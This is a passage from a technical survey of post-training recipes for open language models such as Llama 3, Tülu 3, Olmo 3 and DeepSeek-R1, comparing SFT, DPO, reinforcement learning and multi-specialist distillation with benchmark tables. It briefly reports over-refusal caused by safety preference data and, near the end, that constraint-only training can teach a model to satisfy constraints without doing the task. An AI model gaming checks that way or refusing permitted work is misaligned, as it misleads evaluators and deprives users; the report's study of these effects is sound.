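| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT, reinforcement learning |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | SFT, a variant of DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think | December 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning |
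| MiMo Flash V2 | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialists, distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, three stages of reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |

### From rounds to stages

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model, sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring ones, trained on them with SFT and then ran DPO. Each round started from the best models of the previous one. Llama 3 used no online reinforcement learning, and its reward model only filtered answers. Llama 2, a year earlier, had also gone through several rounds, but with PPO and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

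The rounds still trained Llama 3 on answers from more recent versions of the model than a single offline stage would have. Meta updated the model that generated the answers only between rounds, so the recipe is in effect semi-online training with very long gaps between updates.

Tülu 3 ran SFT, length-normalised DPO and RLVR once each, in that order, instead of in repeated rounds. The team started from Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and used a different mix of preference data for each size. The RLVR prompts came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and from a new set of instructions with IFEval-style constraints. Lambert and colleagues list a single reward model, with 8 billion parameters, for all three sizes. They also kept a second set of benchmarks and did not look at its scores during development, so that they could check how far their choices had overfitted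 to the first set.

OLMo 2, the institute's next fully open model family, followed Tülu 3 in using model-judged preference pairs and verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* adds code and general chat to the reinforcement learning stage and introduces preference pairs that need no judge.

### The three branches of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter sizes, and its recipe has three branches. Think models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Instruct models answer directly, which is faster and cheaper for everyday requests. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and are meant for research. The table gives the settings for the 7-billion-parameter versions, using the maths model as the RL-Zero example.

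| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model | Think model after SFT | Base model |
| SFT examples | 2.27 million | 2.15 million | None |
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 260,000 | None |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 104,869 | 171,950 | 13,314 |
| Reinforcement learning steps | 1,400 | 450 | 2,000 |
| Prompts per step | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 8 | 8 |
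| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

In the SFT stage, Think learns to imitate reasoning traces from two open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. About 753,000 of the examples are maths solutions, with up to 16 different solutions to the same problem. The team already used verifiers at this stage to filter some of the data. For prompts with explicit constraints, it kept only the answers that met them, and for its own set of Python problems, it kept only the programs that passed generated tests. The team made two passes over the data, then averaged the weights of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates.

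The team built 200,000 preference pairs for Think by delta learning. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one, both with reasoning traces. Tülu 3's judging method would have needed such answers from a varied pool of models, but few open models produced reasoning traces at the time. The 32-billion-parameter Think model trained on all 200,000 pairs and the smaller Think model on 150,000. Both runs made one pass with β = 5 and a learning rate below 10⁻⁷, less than a tenth of the rate for Instruct. Neither answer in a pair comes from the model being trained, so the data is entirely off-policy.

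Reinforcement learning in the Think branch uses 30,186 prompts on maths, the same number on constraints, 23,110 on code and 21,387 on general chat. Programs check the responses in the first three groups. Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, judges the chat responses, sometimes against a reference answer. A model therefore scores the responses to about a fifth of the prompts, compared with 29% in the Instruct branch.

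One source of chat prompts was WildChat, which contains a great deal of role-play. In an intermediate set of about 58,000 prompts, the fictional character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times. The team kept at most ten prompts mentioning any one character.

To choose the mixture, the team trained an intermediate SFT model on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps and tracked its benchmark scores. It then combined the most promising datasets in roughly equal amounts for each domain, with slightly more data for maths and constraints. The team used the same mixture for the larger model because it didn't have the time or computing power to tune a separate mixture.

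Generating answers takes most of the compute. The 32-billion-parameter run used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to update the model, and the updating machines spent three-quarters of their time waiting. In a typical run, the update took 125 of the roughly 1,000 seconds in each step. To reduce the waiting, the team sends new weights to the generating machines while they are still working, so the policy can change partway through an answer.

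The first 32-billion-parameter Think model completed 750 steps of reinforcement learning in about five days. After its release, the team continued the run for another 21 days on 224 processors, up to step 2,300, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. At the team's price of $2 per processor-hour, the extension cost about $226,000. The team could try a full range of learning rates for DPO in about 18 hours, using 64 processors for each run.

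The Instruct branch starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The new SFT examples have no reasoning traces, and about 228,000 of them teach the model to call external tools such as a search engine. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the 260,000 preference pairs down into 125,000 from delta learning, 125,000 that a GPT model judged and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations.

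Olmo 3's judged pairs differ from Tülu 3's in two ways. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 rates four answers, exactly two of which must come from weaker models. The lowest-rated answer becomes the rejected one, whereas Tülu 3 picks a lower-rated answer at random. The Olmo 3 team introduced both rules after an attempt with a better judge and stronger models failed to improve on OLMo 2's data, apparently because all the answers were good and those in each pair differed little in quality.

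Judges and large models both favour long answers, so such preference pairs also teach a model to be wordy. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

For reinforcement learning, the team used easier maths and code problems than in the Think branch and did not filter them by difficulty. It started runs from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave better answers in informal testing. In 450 steps of 64 prompts each, the model used 28,800 groups, only about a sixth of the prompt pool, not counting the uniform groups that the algorithm discarded.

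**RL-Zero.** The team released five kinds of RL-Zero model, for maths, code, following constraints, general chat and a mixture of these. It wanted to give researchers a test bed with known training data, because a benchmark problem that appears in pretraining can make almost any reward seem to work. The team removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the benchmarks, and those that the base model solved in all eight attempts. RL-Zero training starts from the base model but not quite from scratch, because the team deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the last part of pretraining.

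Others have been able to rerun the sequence because it is fully open. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) did so in *WildTrace* to test whether outsiders can detect which texts a model trained on. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts, using 32 processors. They needed a realistic recipe with fully known data, which an open-weight model could not have provided.

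### Stopping after preference tuning

Training for SmolLM3, Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model, ends with preference tuning, as Llama 3's did. Before SFT, the model goes through mid-training, which is extra pretraining on selected text with many reasoning traces. The preference stage uses anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that constrains the implicit rewards to limit drift from the reference model.

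Siri, in *From Base to Reasoning Model*, applied this recipe to Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and added the missing reinforcement learning stage. One researcher did the work in weeks on one machine with eight processors. Mid-training made four passes over about 35 billion tokens, SFT made four passes over about 2.5 billion, and preference tuning made one pass over its data. Reinforcement learning then ran for up to 400 steps on about 200,000 maths problems.

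The small machine affected the data as well as the speed. Preference tuning keeps a reference model in memory beside the policy, so Siri had to lower the maximum length from SmolLM3's 24,576 tokens to 8,192. This removed the long examples, which were the ones with reasoning traces. The preference stage in this reproduction therefore trained mainly on short, direct answers, and is weak evidence of how SmolLM3's own stage affects reasoning. In the reinforcement learning stage, Siri compared GSPO with Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization and a third method, and found broadly similar learning trends. Siri attributes this similarity to the model's dense design and to training on answers generated by a nearly current version of the model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model.

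### Reinforcement learning without a DPO stage

DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the centre of the recipe. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, with no SFT, and called the result R1-Zero. According to Lambert and Timbers, R1-Zero supplied reasoning behaviour for the full run and was not meant as a separate product. The full run had four stages:

1. A "cold-start" SFT stage gave the model examples of reasoning to imitate before any reinforcement learning.
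2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems made correct solutions more likely.
3. The model wrote new answers, the team filtered them, and a second SFT stage trained on those it kept.
4. A final stage of reinforcement learning produced the finished model.

DeepSeek then passed the ability on to smaller dense models through distillation, training them on the larger model's output. Llama 3 and R1 both alternate between filtering a model's answers and using SFT to imitate those that remain. In R1, however, the model that writes those answers has already been trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT consolidates the results of that training.

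Two open-weight Chinese models from early 2026 simplify the order of stages in different ways. Kimi K2.5 has one SFT stage on text alone, then a joint stage of reinforcement learning on text and images. The joint stage covers coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps and uses tools. GLM-5 has reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks and finally on general ones. Its developers add distillation between stages, presumably so that later stages don't erase earlier gains.

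Lambert and Timbers list no DPO stage for R1, GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. Their outline covers each model in only a line or two, so a small preference step could be missing. But a developer who already runs reinforcement learning at this scale has less need for DPO, because a judge or reward model can supply rewards for chat in the same system, as in Olmo 3.

### Merging specialists into one model

Training every ability in one run eventually sets them against each other. Lambert and Timbers give this as one reason for the main new pattern of 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Another is that separate teams can train specialists in parallel. The method works as follows:

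1. Developers train several specialists, for example in maths, code and agentic tasks, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
2. A single student model, which will become the finished product, writes an answer to a prompt.
3. The specialist for that type of prompt reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

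If T(*x*) is the specialist for prompt *x*, the loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

Suppose the student has correctly found that Beth has 96 cookies and must now choose between "÷" and "×". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the maths specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence at this position is 0.51. A simpler version of the method scores only the token the student wrote, which would give "÷" a score of log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and "×" a score of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Each token gets its own score in place of GRPO's advantage, so a mistake at this step no longer lowers the probability of the correct step before it.

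The loss is closely related to the objective that DPO and reinforcement learning share. If the reward is log(π<sub>T</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) and β is 1, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes the negative KL divergence between the student and the specialist over the whole answer. The student is therefore maximising the specialist's implicit reward, as DPO defines it. The signal comes from the specialist rather than from a verifier or a judge, though the specialist may have been trained with both.

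Ordinary SFT on the specialists' answers is simpler than on-policy distillation, and DeepSeek used it for V3.2 in December 2025. It trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, combined them through SFT on their output, and finished with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student that only imitates its teachers' text never learns what to do after its own mistakes, because the teachers did not make them. DeepSeek V4 moved to on-policy distillation four months after V3.2. MiMo Flash V2 had introduced the multi-teacher version in January, and Nemotron 3 Ultra runs it twice, with refreshed teachers in the second round. MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, instead combines three specialists through SFT and then returns to reinforcement learning.

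Later reports give more detail about the settings. Solar Open 2 has twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. These do not all fit on the processors at once, so its developers store them in ordinary memory and load each one when the student needs it. The student learns from each specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student that starts as a general SFT model and learns from seven specialists, using only their probabilities for the tokens the student wrote. Each batch has 512 prompts with one answer to each, and the loss does not include verifier rewards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

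These reports present the method as an engineering choice and do not compare the total computation it requires with that of a single run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on small Qwen3 models in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. They used GRPO to train one specialist on maths and another on code, both from the student's own starting point, and then distilled them into the student. Training and distilling the specialists matched the accuracy of a joint GRPO run on both subjects with 42% less computation. The distillation added only 5.2% to the computation used to train the specialists.

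Liu and colleagues found that a specialist that started as a copy of the student was a much better teacher than a larger, ready-made model. With the larger teachers, the students' answers often grew until they hit the length limit, and plain GRPO usually reached higher accuracy for the same computation. The students had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the saving may not carry over to models like DeepSeek V4.

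Specialists trained from the same starting model also allow shortcuts. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) initialises the student by merging the specialists' weights, then trains it on prompts that the specialists solve and the student doesn't. With six specialists, the student kept 97.0% of their average gain, against 79.8% for the best earlier method. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the merged weights directly. Within a single linear layer, matching the specialists is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which requires only running each specialist on a few hundred of its own answers. If this works with large models and many specialists, developers could skip the distillation run, though not the reinforcement learning that produces the specialists. Neither shortcut works for specialists whose architecture differs from the student's.

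### Where DPO remains in 2026

New recipes still use DPO, but at different stages. *Thomson* (2026) puts it first, as a cheaper way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and has no separate SFT stage. Where a task needs examples of the right format, it adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, much as Pang and colleagues did for maths. The first DPO stage covers a broad mixture of preferences, and the second trains the model on long research tasks with tools, at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens.

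*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reserves DPO for writing, instruction following and safety, on the grounds that people can compare two pieces of writing more easily than they can specify the ideal one. It uses the conventional settings of β = 0.1 and a single pass. For the safety pairs, the developers first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers, but the model assigned this text low probability, and training on it caused too many refusals and damaged other abilities. They avoided both problems by using a system prompt to make the SFT model write its own refusals. The chosen answers therefore resemble the policy's own, whereas delta learning takes them from another model. Olmo 3's pairs are meant to add ability, while the safety pairs only have to make the model choose refusals it can already write.

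*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, places DPO after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the usual order. The 70-billion-parameter model goes through offline DPO and then online DPO, while the 8-billion-parameter model skips the offline stage. For online DPO, the developers take the prompts from Olmo 3's Instruct preference data, discard the stored answers and train on new ones, with β = 0.1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens. A final self-distillation stage aligns the models with a written charter.

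Ending with preference training could undo earlier gains. Lanchantin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on chat after maths. But their chat prompts all came from everyday conversations, whereas about a tenth of the prompts in Olmo 3's preference data concern maths and a sixth concern code, which may help preserve earlier gains.

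## What does each stage add on maths benchmarks?

How much each stage adds varies widely between models. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning produced more than two-thirds of the improvement on AIME 2025. These gains depend largely on what the model could do when each stage began and how developers ran the stage, so the figures don't measure the value of DPO or RLVR in general.

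### Tülu 3: most of the gain came from DPO

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of each stage.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 70B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 405B | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

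These 2024 results are still useful for comparing the stages, although Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a small model from late 2025, scores 87.3% on MATH. At 8 billion parameters, DPO contributed 10.5 of the 12.2 points gained on MATH and 8.1 of the 11.4 gained on GSM8K. The DPO stage took 10 hours on eight processors, compared with 65 hours for RLVR on the same number, although Lambert and colleagues kept a checkpoint from before the end of the RLVR run.

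At 70 billion parameters, RLVR added almost nothing. GSM8K scores had little room to improve, and the policy hardly changed during training, with a KL divergence well below 1 throughout. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the learning rate, a third of the one for the 8-billion-parameter model, was too low. They had tried a higher rate, but the divergence rose sharply early in the run and average scores dropped. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much RLVR could add at this size.

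The pattern is reversed for the largest model, where DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4, so nearly half of the RLVR gain made up for the earlier loss. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the GSM8K score rose slightly during DPO.

The team also used MATH to guide decisions during development, but held out DeepMind Mathematics, a set of problems in 56 categories. Scores on the two tests are quite different.

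| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B | DeepMind Mathematics | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

DPO's large gains almost disappear on the unseen test, where RLVR adds more than DPO at 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model as Tülu 3 70B, scores 6.6 points lower than Tülu 3 on MATH but 12.6 points higher on DeepMind Mathematics.

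Lambert and colleagues conclude that their development process overfitted to MATH to some extent, and they think formatting is the main reason. MATH solutions usually use LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the Tülu 3 models had learned to write LaTeX even where the unseen DeepMind test didn't call for it. This often disrupted their reasoning and prevented the checker from finding the answer. The DeepMind scores may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability, but some of the improvement on MATH may also come from learning its format. During development, a more flexible method of extracting answers from the models' output raised some MATH scores by up to 10 points without any change to the model.

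RLVR training matched the format of the tests even more closely. Each maths problem came after the standard worked examples used in evaluation. The team marked MATH answers with the same flexible method as on the test, and chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint for its scores on MATH and IFEval. Some other runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, but those models tended to be worse at other tasks.

### OLMo 2: three runs of reinforcement learning

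OLMo 2 used a similar recipe, but its 13-billion-parameter model went through three runs of RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on this model family, describes a first run on a mixture of GSM8K, MATH and prompts with constraints. Afterwards, the model scored lower on both maths tests than an earlier development version had. Having seen these results, the team ran RLVR again on GSM8K alone, which raised the GSM8K score, and then on MATH alone, which raised both scores further.

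### Olmo 3: the starting point matters most

Olmo 3 uses harder tests. The table covers the Think and Instruct models. In the last two columns, RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | – |
| Think 7B | AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | – |
| Think 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | – |
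| Think 32B | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Think 32B | AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Instruct 7B | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | – |
| Instruct 7B | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 | – |
| Instruct 7B | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | – |
| Instruct 32B | MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | – |
| Instruct 32B | AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 | – |
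| Instruct 32B | AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | – |

The Instruct models gain far more from both later stages, but they also start much lower, partly because of how they are trained. Their training begins with the Think model after SFT, which at 7 billion parameters scored 57.6% on AIME 2025. A second round of SFT on direct answers reduced this to 7.2%. DPO and reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.5%, so much of the gain may come from recovering skills the model had already learned.

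An experiment by the Olmo 3 team supports this reading. The team trained an intermediate Instruct model with and without the Think model's SFT stage first. Including that stage raised the model's MATH score from 60.3% to 65.9%, even though its answers showed no trace of the longer reasoning style. The model therefore kept some of what it had learned in that stage after it was trained to answer directly.

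The Think models had less to gain, especially on MATH. For the 7-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning lowered the AIME 2024 score by 3.0 points and raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.9. Its average across the two tests was 63.6% after SFT, 68.7% after DPO and 68.1% after reinforcement learning. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop on AIME 2024, because scores on that test varied by only about half a point when the team repeated an evaluation, but the drop is equivalent to only about one question.

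Gains measured in points can also understate a later stage's effect, since fewer errors remain for it to correct. On MATH, DPO raised the larger Instruct model's score by 12.2 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 6.8. Yet the two stages removed similar shares of the errors they started with, 48% for DPO and 51% for reinforcement learning.

### Longer runs and longer answers

For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, whether DPO or reinforcement learning added more depended on how long the developers ran reinforcement learning. DPO added 4.5 points on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning had added 1.8 points after 750 steps and 7.4 after 2,300. Progress was, if anything, slightly faster over the last 1,550 steps, at 0.36 points per 100 steps compared with 0.24 before. The team stopped for lack of computing power and reports that performance had not yet levelled off.

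More training steps don't always produce a larger gain. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model gained 12.1 points on AIME 2025 in 450 steps, while the Think model of the same size gained 1.9 points in 1,400. The Instruct model had much more room to improve.

Answer length also affects the comparison, since models tend to score higher on MATH and AIME when they write more. The Olmo 3 team deliberately gave up some of these points when it filtered the Instruct branch's preference pairs by length. The resulting model was more concise and scored lower on maths than one trained on unfiltered pairs, but it did better after reinforcement learning. The team suggests that a concise model makes better use of a limited number of tokens. The Instruct scores after DPO therefore understate how much DPO alone could have added on maths, and some of the later gain may come from regaining points lost to the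 length filter.

The limit on answer length during reinforcement learning seems to have mattered less. The team tried both limits, about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, at both model sizes and found that benchmark scores hardly changed. It chose the shorter limit for the smaller Instruct model and the longer one for the larger because the other combinations behaved badly in informal testing. The larger model gained almost three times as many points on AIME 2025, but the longer limit probably doesn't explain most of that difference.

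Reinforcement learning also helps more when the training problems resemble the test. OMEGA is a benchmark with 55 types of maths problem, and about half of the maths prompts for the Think models came from its training set. The larger Think model scored 43.1% on OMEGA after SFT, 45.2% after DPO, 50.6% after the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 53.4% after the longer run. OMEGA is one of the few maths tests on which the first 750 steps added more than DPO.

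### Why a stage's gain is not the method's gain

The stages differ in both data and method, but the Olmo 3 team ran some experiments that changed fewer things at once. In one, it used DPO to train the same early 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on different preference pairs.

| Preference pairs | MATH after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.5 | – |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 71.3 | +5.8 |
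| Pairs from newer models and a better judge | 72.2 | +6.7 |
| The same, with weaker models and the worst answer rejected | 72.6 | +7.1 |
| Delta learning | 79.1 | +13.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs | 80.0 | +14.5 |

With the same method and starting model, the best pairs gave two and a half times the gain of OLMo 2's pairs. If the team had kept the old pairs, its DPO stage would have looked far less useful for maths, and reinforcement learning would probably have had more room to improve the scores.

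A second experiment compared SFT and DPO on the same strong answers. Starting from an early Think model with 7 billion parameters, the team either continued SFT on answers by Qwen3 32B or used them as the chosen answers in DPO. More SFT lowered the AIME 2024 score from 71.0% to 61.0% and the AIME 2025 score from 58.8% to 52.8%. DPO raised the original scores to 75.7% and 66.3%. The only additional data for DPO was the rejected answers, all by a much weaker model. The gain comes from the contrast between good and bad answers, because the good answers alone made the model worse. According to the team, the model had nothing more to gain from imitating these answers because it had already learned from better examples in its first round of SFT.

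Developers also decide how to divide the maths data between stages. When Lambert and colleagues left the maths data out of Tülu 3's SFT mixture, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on MATH after SFT, down from 31.5%. DPO or RLVR might then have produced a larger gain just by covering the maths missing from SFT.

Other tasks can also limit how much a stage adds on maths. When the Olmo 3 team varied the number of preference pairs, chat and logic scores levelled off or fell after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. The team compromised by ending the DPO stage before it had produced its largest possible gain on maths.

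### A comparison on the same problems

Li compared the methods more directly by starting with Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and training them all on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The methods still used different answers for training. SFT used the solutions supplied with the dataset, DPO used stored pairs of the model's own answers, and GRPO sampled new answers throughout training. The table gives the results at 1.5 billion parameters, with GSM8K scores averaged over three runs.

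| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2 | – |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 |

On GSM8K, GRPO scores 3.6 points higher than SFT and 8.9 points higher than DPO. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for these three methods. But GRPO used more than eight times as much computing time as DPO (84 minutes on two processors, compared with 20 minutes on one). It also trained on newly generated answers, which accounted for most of the gap between online and offline training in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues.

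Some versions of GRPO did much worse. GSPO, for example, reached only 39.6% on GSM8K, although this score comes from a checkpoint after the first of three passes over the data. GSPO's advantages in large mixture-of-experts models may therefore not carry over to small dense models.

On MATH, the five methods differ by only 0.54 points. Li describes this as a change in the rankings, with SimPO moving from last place to second and GRPO from first to fourth. However, the order could easily be due to chance, because MATH has 5,000 test problems and a score near 27% therefore has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of problems alone. Li tested only the five trained models on MATH, so the scores don't show whether or how training on GSM8K affected performance.

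Li concludes that the choice of method matters most on tests where answer format is important. But format explains little of the gap between the offline methods at this size, because extracting answers from the output more flexibly changes their GSM8K scores by at most 1.4 points. A simpler explanation is that the models trained only on school-level word problems, which helped them little on competition problems.

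### Do the rankings reverse in larger models?

Li claims that the ranking of the methods reverses at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO comes first and SFT last. This claim applies only to SFT and the offline preference methods, because Li did not run GRPO or any other online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

Even for those methods, the result depends on how the checker finds the answer. Li's main results use strict matching, which requires a particular format. Flexible matching also accepts answers in other formats.

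| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, strict matching mostly measures format. The starting model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT appears to add more than 7 points under the strict rule but loses almost 19 under the flexible one. Li attributes the large rise in strict scores between 3 and 7 billion parameters to model size, but the smaller model was already solving many problems that the strict rule marked wrong.

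At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beats DPO by 2.0 points under strict matching but trails it by 4.0 under flexible matching. A correct answer can pass the strict rule and fail the flexible one, presumably because the model wrote another number after it. Under both rules, SFT falls from first place among the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion.

The cause of that fall is uncertain because Li changed the training method along with the model size. The largest models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Li argues that LoRA can't be responsible because it gave nearly the same scores as full training at 3 billion parameters. But that comparison used the strict scores, which format distorts, and Li had no full training run at 7 billion. Li also used the same learning rate at every size and with LoRA, so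 SFT may have gained only 0.6 points because the run barely changed the model. Another possible reason is that a stronger model has less to learn from GSM8K's short solutions than from comparing its own answers.

### Other results on small models

A second direct comparison also shows GRPO far ahead at one model size, but it has similar problems. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) trained four Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with each method. DPO made three passes over about 1,200 preference pairs from GSM8K, and GRPO made one pass over a similar number of problems with four answers to each. Both used LoRA and compressed the models to 4-bit form to save memory.

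| Model size | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| 3B | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| 7B | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| 14B | 74.0 | 75.5 |

The scores are percentages of 200 GSM8K test questions, so GRPO's lead at 14 billion parameters is only three questions. Its lead at 7 billion is much too large to be chance. However, Lambert and colleagues measured 83.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model before any such training, and Li measured 75.8%. The prompts and numerical precision differed, but neither trained model matched these scores. The comparison may therefore reflect how badly each training run disrupted the model, or how often the checker missed its answer, more than what each method taught it. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the drop at 3 billion parameters to using the same settings for every size. Formatting is another possible cause, since Li found that Qwen 2.5 Instruct at that size often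 gave correct answers in the wrong format.

Reinforcement learning can help on harder problems than those in GSM8K. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with no DPO stage. For a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters, adding reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 33.3% to 43.3%, AIME 2025 from 27.3% to 39.3%, and Math500 from 73.8% to 77.4%. These runs were baselines for a new method, so the researchers had less reason to tune them for the best result.

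The effect of GRPO training on GSM8K problems also depends on what the model has already learned. Ghosh and colleagues tested three small models on several other benchmarks before and after this training. The table gives pass@1 with groups of 16 answers. GSM-Plus is a set of altered GSM8K problems.

| Model | GSM-Plus | Math500 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 33.5 → 36.5 | 70.8 → 75.7 | 1.3 → 6.2 |
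| Nemotron Mini 4B | 9.1 → 20.3 | 11.6 → 13.3 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 25.6 → 30.8 | 15.0 → 16.1 | 0 → 0 |

All three models improved on problems similar to those in training, but only the first improved much on harder ones. It is the smallest of the three, but it had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its gain on AIME 2026 amounts to one or two questions. Nemotron's GSM-Plus result differed considerably between the two training runs.

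With a very weak starting model, GRPO may have almost no correct answers to reinforce. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a model with 135 million parameters that solved 24 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems (1.8%) after SFT. At that rate, a group of eight answers has only about a 14% chance of containing a correct one. The model solved 21 problems after GRPO with a 192-token limit on answers, and 16 after a run with a 320-token limit. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. After the 320-token run, the checker could find an answer in only 75.6% of the model's responses.

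## What does each stage add on instruction following?

DPO produced most or all of the improvement on AlpacaEval, the test of general helpfulness, in the six Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models below. On constraints that a program can check, Tülu 3 8B gained most from DPO, whereas the Olmo 3 Think models lost a little during DPO and gained a lot from reinforcement learning. Training only on constraints raises constraint scores further, but it can teach a model to meet the constraint without doing the task.

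### Scores after each stage

The table gives Tülu 3's scores. IFEval counts a prompt as correct only if the answer meets every constraint, and the IFEval scores here use the loose rule. The 8-billion-parameter figures come from Pyatkin and colleagues, who tested the released checkpoints. The other figures come from Lambert and colleagues.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
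| 8B | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
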